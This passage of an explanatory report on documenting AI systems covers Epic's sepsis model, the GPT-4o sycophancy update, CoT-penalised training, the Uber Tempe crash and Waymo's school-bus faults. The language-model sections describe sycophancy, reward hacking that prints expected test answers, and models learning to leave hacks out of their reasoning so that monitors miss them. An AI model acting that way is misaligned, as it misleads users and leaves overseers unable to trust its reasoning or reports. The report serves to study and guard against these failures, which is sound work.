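| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model was no better than chance before doctors acted. This affected most cases, because signs of treatment came before the formal criteria in 85 per cent of hospitalisations with sepsis. Some of the fall in performance could be because a model has less data early in a stay. But the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the researchers suspect some of the inputs encode clinicians' suspicions. The kidney-injury models that D'Amour's group tested depended on hospital routine in a similar way.

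The alarm may still have been useful. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that a study at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, found that patients got antibiotics faster and did better with Epic's warning system. An alert can speed up treatment even when a doctor already suspects a problem, for instance by prompting a colleague to act. Accuracy tests don't measure that benefit, or the time that staff lose to false alarms.

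### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that development had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, so the study can't have prompted it. Epic replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees and let each health system train the model on its own patients. It also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that combines signs of suspected infection and failing organs. Sepsis-3 came out in 2016, two years before the first model's release, but Epic may be right in saying that the definition didn't exist when it developed that model.

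The new target is better, but it still depends partly on doctors' decisions. Researchers usually identify suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspects still counts as not having it. Dutta and colleagues also list medication among the second version's inputs, so leakage is still worth testing for.

In an early independent test, Currey and Tarabichi (2025) found that the updated model had an AUC of 0.90 in an emergency department, compared with 0.77 for the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) then followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

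| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Correct alerts | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, and its AUC was close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests. It still performed reasonably well, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. The 2021 findings therefore no longer describe Epic's current model, but they still matter to some hospitals because more than 100 organisations were using the original version in August 2025.

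The table also shows why one hospital's results don't reliably predict another's. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon because sepsis was less common at MetroHealth. Michigan missed 40 per cent of cases at a threshold of 14 and would have missed more at Emory's threshold of 37.

### Three definitions and two ways of counting

Dutta and colleagues ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, on 198,494 encounters. They trained it locally on Sepsis-3 and then checked the same scores against three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, SEP-1 (which US hospitals use for quality reporting), and the Adult Sepsis Event (a definition for public health surveillance).

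| Definition | Cases | AUC | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The last column uses alert thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms. SEP-1 gives the best AUC and Sepsis-3 the most correct alerts, so a vendor could honestly advertise either result. A development record therefore needs to include the exact definition of a case next to any AUC.

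The second version's leakage looks much smaller than the first's, but it may not be zero. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance when they counted only predictions from before clinicians recognised sepsis. That is too generous, because their Sepsis-3 AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In Kamran and colleagues' data, that test was the first sign of treatment in 47 per cent of sepsis cases.

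Evaluators must also choose whether to count patients or predictions. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and most evaluations keep only each patient's highest. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system, using the version of the model without local training. Counting patients gave an AUC of 0.86, with 14.5 per cent of alerts correct. Testing the scores every hour against whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an average AUC of 0.62, with 4 per cent of alerts correct, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

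The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences. It is also less favorable than other studies' results, perhaps because Tuttle and colleagues compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, with a 12-hour window, and found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85.

The Tufts results also show how little a better model can change the share of correct alerts (PPV). Measured per patient, the second version had a sensitivity of 62 per cent and a specificity of 87.6 per cent, both better than the first version's at Michigan in 2021. But only 3.3 per cent of the Tufts patients had sepsis, so PPV rose only from 12 to 14.5 per cent. At Michigan's earlier prevalence of 6.6 per cent, it would have been about 26 per cent.

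### What each hospital has to measure

Before release, a careful reader of a development record for the first sepsis model could have suspected leakage, because the record would have listed antibiotics among the inputs and a clinician's intervention as the time of onset. A second warning sign would have been that the cases came from billing codes. Epic could then have run a test like Kamran and colleagues' on its own data, since the health records it used include the timing of orders.

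Jercich reports that the Michigan researchers criticised the model as opaque, while Epic said its customers had "complete transparency". Both claims can be true, because Epic shares the details of its models with customers but not with the public. A hospital could have checked the inputs against the target, but an independent researcher would have needed a customer's access to do so.

The hospital still has to measure its own prevalence, choose a threshold, count the alerts that follow, and check whether the model gets the inputs it needs in time. The second version's scores are unreliable in the first hour without a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30 per cent of patients with sepsis at Michigan and 10 per cent at Emory because these patients met the criteria within that hour and before the blood count was available. The difference comes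 partly from how quickly each hospital draws and processes blood, which no developer could know in advance. The hospital needs another way to spot sepsis in such patients, and should record it in its architecture description.

Alert settings also need testing as part of the running system, because a hospital that tests the model without them is testing a different system from the one its nurses will use. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours, to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence at Tufts, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think early false alarms were silencing later alerts for the same patients as sepsis approached. Silencing may still be worthwhile, because staff who get 24 false alerts for every true one will start ignoring them.

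Mass General Brigham and Tufts measured the model's performance safely by running it silently, so that it calculated scores but nobody saw them. This also avoids a problem that Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their own study. Live alerts can prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help determine who counts as having sepsis. Doctors' responses to the alerts can therefore make the model look more accurate.

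Local training also changes who has to keep the development record. At Mass General Brigham, Epic chose the model type, inputs and hyperparameters, while the hospital matched the inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters, so neither organisation could write the full record alone. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. Each organisation that trains it locally has a different model under the same name, with its own training data and test results to document.

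## Two language models: reward signals and what the tests missed

The hospital models learned from records of what had happened to patients. No such record exists of the best reply to someone who asks whether to quit their job, so chatbot developers rely partly on reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a reward signal scores them, and training makes higher-scoring replies more likely. If the signal rewards the wrong thing, the model will do more of it. This probably happened at OpenAI in 2025, and the evidence is clearer for a training run that Google described in 2026.

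### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The longer of OpenAI's two accounts, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

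OpenAI trained its updates in two steps. It fine-tuned a pretrained model on good replies written by people or existing models, then applied reinforcement learning with several reward signals for whether replies were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave. The April update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

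OpenAI then ran four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether replies felt helpful and in line with the Model Spec | Some testers found the model slightly "off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | Did not block the release |
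| A/B test, with a small group of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet produced a required test for new models. The testers were mostly uneasy about tone and style. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI had told the testers to focus on these. OpenAI's account describes the testers' concerns but not their instructions.

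OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions should hold up a model with good test results. It released the update, and later called that the wrong decision. The A/B test deserved less trust than it got, because it counted thumbs ratings, and the new reward signal had just trained the model to earn them. Good ratings were likely whether or not the advice had improved. (The first sepsis model had a similar flaw, since doctors' actions shaped both its target and its evaluation.)

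The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with a user's messages. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Both remedies changed the running system, so an architecture description should include the current system prompt and the earlier model version that engineers can restore.

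### How a small change in weights can tip the balance

Suppose a woman wants to spend her savings on an umbrella shop in a desert town and asks a chatbot for its opinion. One possible reply is candid and the other is flattering. The main reward signal gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. User ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on user ratings and 1 − w the weight on the main signal, the total rewards are

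R(candid) = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

R(flattering) = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds one third. Suppose one team adds user ratings with a weight of 0.2, and another adds a signal based on how long people keep chatting, which has the same weight and gives each reply the same score as the user ratings do. With either addition alone, the candid reply leads by 0.74 to 0.66. With both, the flattering reply leads by 0.72 to 0.68. Each team could test its own change, find nothing wrong and approve it. Similarly, two separate corrections at the apple plant combined to produce one bad cut-off.

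A lead of 0.04 sounds harmless, but training can amplify it. One common form of reinforcement learning limits how far a model moves from its starting point. If training runs until the model settles, the odds of a flattering reply become

odds after = odds before × exp((R(flattering) − R(candid)) / β)

where β is a setting that keeps the model closer to its starting point when it is larger. Take β = 0.02 and a model that flatters one time in five, so the odds before are 0.25. With one added signal, flattering replies fall to about 0.5 per cent. With both, they rise to about 65 per cent.

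OpenAI did not give the real weights or say how it combined its signals in either account, so the arithmetic shows only that OpenAI's favoured explanation could be right.

### What OpenAI knew and what it guessed

In its shorter account, OpenAI said without qualification that the cause was its excessive focus on short-term feedback. In the longer one, from 2 May, it more tentatively attributed the problem to the combination of changes.

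| Claim | How firmly OpenAI made it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal from thumbs ratings | As fact |
| No launch test tracked sycophancy | As fact |
| Each change may have contributed when combined with the others | "Early assessment" |
| Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down | A belief |
| User ratings amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

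The previous version was more balanced, so the update as a whole is the likely cause of the sycophancy, but restoring the old version couldn't show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI could have trained eight versions, one for each combination of the three named changes, and measured sycophancy in each. Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of design to separate the effects of two optimisers. Removing one change at a time would take fewer training runs and would at least show whether the thumbs signal was necessary for the problem. Neither account describes either experiment.

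Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticised the first account as "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem after a computer outage. The second account is unusually detailed about how a company trains and releases a chatbot. But a good postmortem also includes reproducing the fault, and without that step the thumbs signal is strongly suspected but unconfirmed as the cause.

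According to the shorter account, people rate a reply within seconds, while the umbrella shop may take a year to fail, so a sincere thumbs-up can reward bad advice. This would be true even if the weights had been perfect. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a better target but much harder to measure.

OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release procedure, and said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to publish known limitations with small updates as well as big ones. The promise to let testers' judgement block a launch is the easiest to break when a launch is late, but it is probably the most valuable, because a sycophancy test covers only a problem that OpenAI already knows about.

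### A penalty on written reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading this text for signs of misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching only what a model does.

Developers look for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a faulty program might write code that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. The trick often appears in the model's reasoning.

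Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for such shortcuts. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, this was a small run and not part of any production model, so the results don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

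| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A simple model of the rewards shows why this can happen. Say an honest attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time, a hack always succeeds, and success earns 1 point. The penalty λ applies when the reasoning mentions a hack.

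| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 |
| Hack, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 − λ |
| Hack, not mentioned | 1 |

The model gets the highest reward by hacking and leaving the hack out of its reasoning, however large λ is. A larger penalty only increases the advantage of leaving it out.

Penalising the hack itself can work better. If a check of the finished solution detects a hack with probability d and then applies the penalty, the average reward for hacking is 1 − dλ, which is lower than the reward for honest work once dλ exceeds 0.4. But the check has to find every kind of hack. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that training against the hacks people notice may leave others in place.

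Google had better evidence about the cause than OpenAI because it had another run for comparison. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty suppressed the mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26 per cent rise in signs of hacking, since models can also learn to hack more during ordinary training. One pair of small runs also can't show how strong the effect would be in a larger model.

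### Why a quiet monitor can mislead

People who run a model may monitor its reasoning as a safeguard. OpenAI does this to detect reward hacking and other misbehaviour, including in AI agents it uses internally. The monitor is part of the running system, so it belongs in the architecture description, but how well it works depends on what happened during the model's training.

Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 tasks and hacks 500 of them. The monitor flags every hack that the reasoning mentions and misses the rest. Applying Google's figures, and treating the 26 per cent rise as a rise in the number of hacks, gives these results:

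| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 500 | 630 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 444 | 401 |
| Missed | 56 | 229 |

Alarms fell by 10 per cent while missed hacks quadrupled. An operator who tracked only alarms would conclude that the agent had improved. The improvement would look even larger with a cruder monitor that counted hacking words, because those words fell by 61 per cent. The gap between the two declines suggests that many of the remaining mentions had become shorter, although the two measures may not count exactly the same thing.

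Anyone who relies on the reasoning therefore needs to know whether training penalised it. If it did, the absence of suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence of good behaviour, and the operator should check more of the finished work directly. The same caution applies to investigators who read the reasoning after an accident and safety teams that use it to judge a model before release.

### When the error reaches released models

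As far as the public is concerned, Google's run was an experiment, but similar errors have affected products. Redwood Research reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the model's reasoning to its reward signal in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem.

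OpenAI scanned its old training runs with a new automated tool and found that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during reinforcement learning. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists several released models whose reasoning had been open to grading, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well people could monitor these models, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still aims never to grade the reasoning.

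That result is consistent with Google's. A reward signal based partly on the reasoning won't necessarily penalise anything in it, whereas Google's run applied a penalty aimed at shortcuts. The amount of grading probably matters too. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored only 1.5 per cent of episodes, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

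The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. Graders gave similar scores with and without access to the reasoning, and OpenAI's measure of how easy the models were to monitor stayed fairly constant. But these averages could hide a rare effect. If the reasoning mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes, and the grader marked down only those, the penalty would apply to 15 episodes per million (the review gives 150, apparently an arithmetic error). Training might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without visibly changing any average.

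Whether 15 in a million is enough to matter depends on how much reinforcement learning the model went through. OpenAI knows that figure but treats it as commercially sensitive, so an outside assessor who knows that the error happened still cannot estimate how much it matters. The reviewer put the chance that the grading had suppressed this sort of evidence at about 3 per cent, a personal guess but a useful indication of scale.

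### Entries that would carry the warning forward

Both problems arose because training raises whatever the reward signal scores. At OpenAI the score probably rose partly because people like agreement, and in Google's run it rose when the reasoning left out the shortcut. A test could reveal either problem only if it measured something that training had not already raised. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a well-known example from a video game. Researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right. It would have passed any number of tests with the coin in its usual place, but moving the coin would have exposed the mistake.

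To test for sycophancy, an evaluator can do the equivalent of moving the coin by asking the model for its opinion of the same business plan twice, once as the proud owner and once as a sceptical investor, and comparing the replies. To test for reward hacking, the evaluator can change the test questions after the model has finished its program. Neither test is difficult, but the evaluator has to know that it is needed. A development record can show why if it contains the following entries.

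| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Each reward signal, its source and its weight | Thumbs ratings from ChatGPT users, new in this update |
| What each signal could read | The reasoning as well as the solution, in 8 per cent of episodes |
| Measures used in both training and testing | Thumbs ratings, which also counted in the A/B test |
| Risks that staff discussed but did not test | Sycophancy |
| Testers' unresolved doubts | The model felt slightly "off" |
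| Earlier models whose outputs were used in training | A model whose reasoning had been penalised |

The list includes earlier models because a fault can pass from one model to the next. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of old ones, and Redwood Research points out that a new model may pick up hard-to-monitor reasoning this way. The monitor could then be less reliable than it looks, even if the new model's own training had no errors.

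Companies will least want to share the weight of each signal. They could keep the exact numbers private and still disclose what kinds of signal they used and whether the model's reasoning could affect any of them. More precise information may become available as the science improves. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer might eventually use it to estimate how much a thumbs signal increases flattery, instead of guessing, as OpenAI had to.

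When a reward signal affects how a model should be used, its entry in the list should end with a plain instruction, because the person running the system may not see what follows from the signal alone. For the GPT-4o update this could have been "do not treat user approval as evidence of good advice", and for a model whose reasoning was penalised in training, "check finished work even when the reasoning looks clean". The architecture description should link every monitor that reads the reasoning to the relevant entry for the exact model version in use. OpenAI ran its own model and could have passed such a warning between teams, but it admits that it said too little in its release notes about what had changed.

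The entry on what a signal could read also needs evidence behind it, since Anthropic and OpenAI both believed for a time that their reward signals were not reading the reasoning. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random samples of exactly what the reward signal received. If 8 per cent of episodes contain the error, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ = 99.98%

An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a sample of 100 episodes would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of including an affected one. An automated check is more promising for errors that rare. It would change only the reasoning in many episodes and test whether the reward changes. Developers can repeat the check months later only if they have kept the episodes and the scoring code, so the development record should include the locations of both.

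## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash: failures in the deployed architecture

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV on which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its own driving system hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Most of the faults came from how the parts of the running system worked together, whereas the faults in the two language models began in training.

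The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the vehicle's data and video. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. That seems fair, but it is foreseeable that an operator will look away, and the rest of the design determined what happened when she did.

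### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. the SUV was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, where there was no crosswalk. The radar detected her first, then the lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | None | None | Operator looks down |
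| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects the woman |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static | Lidar detects her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | New class, so no tracking history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | Class unchanged, so history available |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and left lane | History lost at each change |
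| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | History lost again |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Class unchanged |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Steering plan no longer works; one-second braking delay begins |
| About 1 | 43 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Delay ends; alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
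| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Operator takes the wheel |

The SUV slowed slightly in the last few seconds because its route turned right at the next junction, not because of the woman.

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its class, such as following the lane, which was the normal goal for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it treated a woman who had been walking across the road for several seconds as a new, stationary object. When the class stayed the same, the software combined her positions since the last change with the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle, and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it did not predict that she would be in front of the SUV.

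### The parts and what passed between them

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the system in enough detail to draw it as components and data flows. The division below is slightly simplified.

| Component | Receives | Produces | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, radars and cameras | Light and radio reflections | Measurements | None reported |
| Perception software | Measurements | Objects with a class, position and speed | Never classified the woman as a pedestrian |
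| Path prediction | Objects, their goals and history | Likely paths | Lost her history; had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk |
| Motion planning | Likely paths, route map | Steering and speed plan | Planned to steer around her as if she were standing still |
| Emergency handling | Plan, braking needed | Brake command or alarm | Waited one second, then did not brake hard |
| Volvo's collision system | Its own radar and camera data | Warning, brake command | Switched off |
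| Operator | View of the road, alarms | Steering and braking | Was looking down |

Uber limited automatic braking in emergencies to 7 m/s², about three-quarters of what the SUV could achieve on that road. If avoiding a crash needed harder braking, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² each second, the software waited one second so that it could check for a false alarm and the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator that the wait had begun. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the crash after that second, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the SUV gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to make the impact less severe.

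Uber had a reason for each of these choices. It worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake violently and unnecessarily. This was reasonable, since other vehicles had run into the back of its test vehicles in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents before the Tempe crash. Uber switched off Volvo's system during automated driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. It had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash, after a new tablet made it easier to log events.

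These choices depended on each other. The one-second delay was tolerable only if an alert operator was ready to brake. Having only one operator made Volvo's system more important as a backup. An engineer who checked each component against its own specification could have passed all of the emergency software, because it did what Uber had designed it to do.

An EAM diagram could have left out the delay, since EAM's rules don't cover timing. An interface note of the kind Larsen and Moghaddam propose would have listed the fallback for emergency braking as "one person, with no warning".

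### What each document could have shown

A development record could have shown which classes the perception software could recognise, how many training examples showed people pushing bicycles at night, and how well the software did on them. NTSB does not report the training data or test results, so why the classifications changed remains unclear. NTSB says in one passage that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because she was away from a crosswalk, and in another that the system could identify pedestrians but did not assign them the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The second explanation describes a gap in path prediction, which engineers can fix without retraining a classifier.

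A comment on a system-safety mailing list, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, argues that a proper search for hazards would have exposed the unsuitable categories. That is probably right, and someone could have done the search without any machine learning, by going through the list of classes and goals and checking which road users it left out.

Only the architecture description showed the loss of history, the one-second delay, the braking limits and the disconnected Volvo system. None of these would appear in a classifier's test results. An assessor could have found the loss of history by asking what path prediction does when the classifier changes an object's class.

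The environment description should have included people who cross away from crosswalks. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber also trained operators with motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians. The people who ran the training therefore knew to expect jaywalkers, but path prediction did not include jaywalking as a possible goal for pedestrians. The median was another reason to expect them, because its brick pattern looked like a footpath, despite signs against crossing there.

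The environment description should also include the operator, who oversees the system. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the vehicle was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. People are bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and she had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom reviewed the video. When it did, over about ten months, it found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. An environment description that said "a trained operator monitors the road" would have matched company policy but not what happened in the vehicles.

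### Would a better detector have prevented the crash?

A better classifier would probably have helped if it had recognised the woman as a pedestrian and kept that classification. The sensors had already detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The old software could sometimes predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross the road, but only from her observed movement and only if her classification stayed the same. A classifier that consistently labelled her a bicycle wouldn't have helped, because the software would have kept predicting that the bicycle would follow its lane.

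Uber later replayed the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. The new version recognised the victim as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. But Uber had also changed path prediction to keep an object's history and allow for jaywalkers, and the NTSB notes that the new version contained other changes. The simulation therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from better recognition.

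The crash was also avoidable with the original detector. The next table compares four safeguards, assuming the rest of the system stayed the same.

| Safeguard | Seconds before impact when it could act | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive operator | 3.9, as the SUV left a curve | Stops in time if she brakes fully within 1.9 seconds |
| Volvo's collision warning | 2.5 | Leaves a distracted operator little more than a second to look up and brake hard |
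| Volvo's automatic braking | 1.4 | No collision in 17 of 20 simulations; impact below 10 mph in the other three |
| Uber's braking without the one-second delay | 1.2 | Impact at up to 35 mph instead of 39 |

The figures for the operator and the automatic braking come from the NTSB, which took the braking results from Volvo's own simulations. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, and the SUV was going slightly faster than the 43 mph for which Volvo specified its pedestrian braking. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Together, the simulations and the closed-course tests make it likely that automatic braking would have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

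The last row is a rough calculation, and the result is surprisingly poor. Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up meant that reaching 7 m/s² took 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The SUV was travelling at 19.3 m/s, so its speed after 1.2 seconds would have been

19.3 − ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 15.7 m/s

or about 35 mph. Counting the slowdown already under way for the turn would take off a few more mph. Removing the delay, the most notorious part of the design, would have achieved little unless Uber also let the brakes act faster. After the crash Uber did both, and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s² each second. With that limit and the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been in the low twenties.

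Uber also moved its radars to another frequency, kept Volvo's system on, and put a second person back in the vehicle. It reported no increase in false emergency braking, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result doesn't show how the changes would work at 45 mph. The new frequency weakens the case for having switched Volvo's system off.

A better classifier would have removed one cause of this crash, but the car would still have had the same delay and its automatic braking disabled when it next encountered something unfamiliar, perhaps a person on a mobility scooter. An attentive operator or working automatic braking would protect people the classifier misidentifies for any reason.

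### A software update and a stopped school bus

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with no operator in the driver's seat to brake. In 2025, some of them stopped for a school bus and then drove past it while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo explained the fault in a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

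According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its vehicles from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting robotaxi was blocking a school bus, and the older feature then moved the robotaxi out of the way.

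Neither part was necessarily faulty by itself. The new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average, and keeping out of a bus's way is normally good driving. The important test was to run the new predictions with the old feature at a stopped school bus. A development record for the new method could have listed every change and still omitted the old feature, which belongs in the architecture description.

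Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. The company began installing a fix on 5 November and had updated all the affected vehicles by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. It recalled 3,067 vehicles in December and reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation on 17 October. Its investigation form, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists media reports as the reason.

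The fix prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a robotaxi that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. The robotaxi then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, with human drivers, also passed the bus.

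The weak point here was a fallback that let a stopped vehicle proceed after one wrong answer from a person. The new prediction method may not have contributed. An architecture description should specify what remote staff can see, how long they have to answer, and which of the vehicle's own detections they can override. Waymo could require a second confirmation before a robotaxi passes anything that looks like a school bus, though this would cause some unnecessary waiting.

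In November 2026 the regulator began reviewing whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. This is worrying, but the fix may still have reduced the rate of violations. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, so even a much lower rate could produce more incidents over the longer period that followed. The review has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

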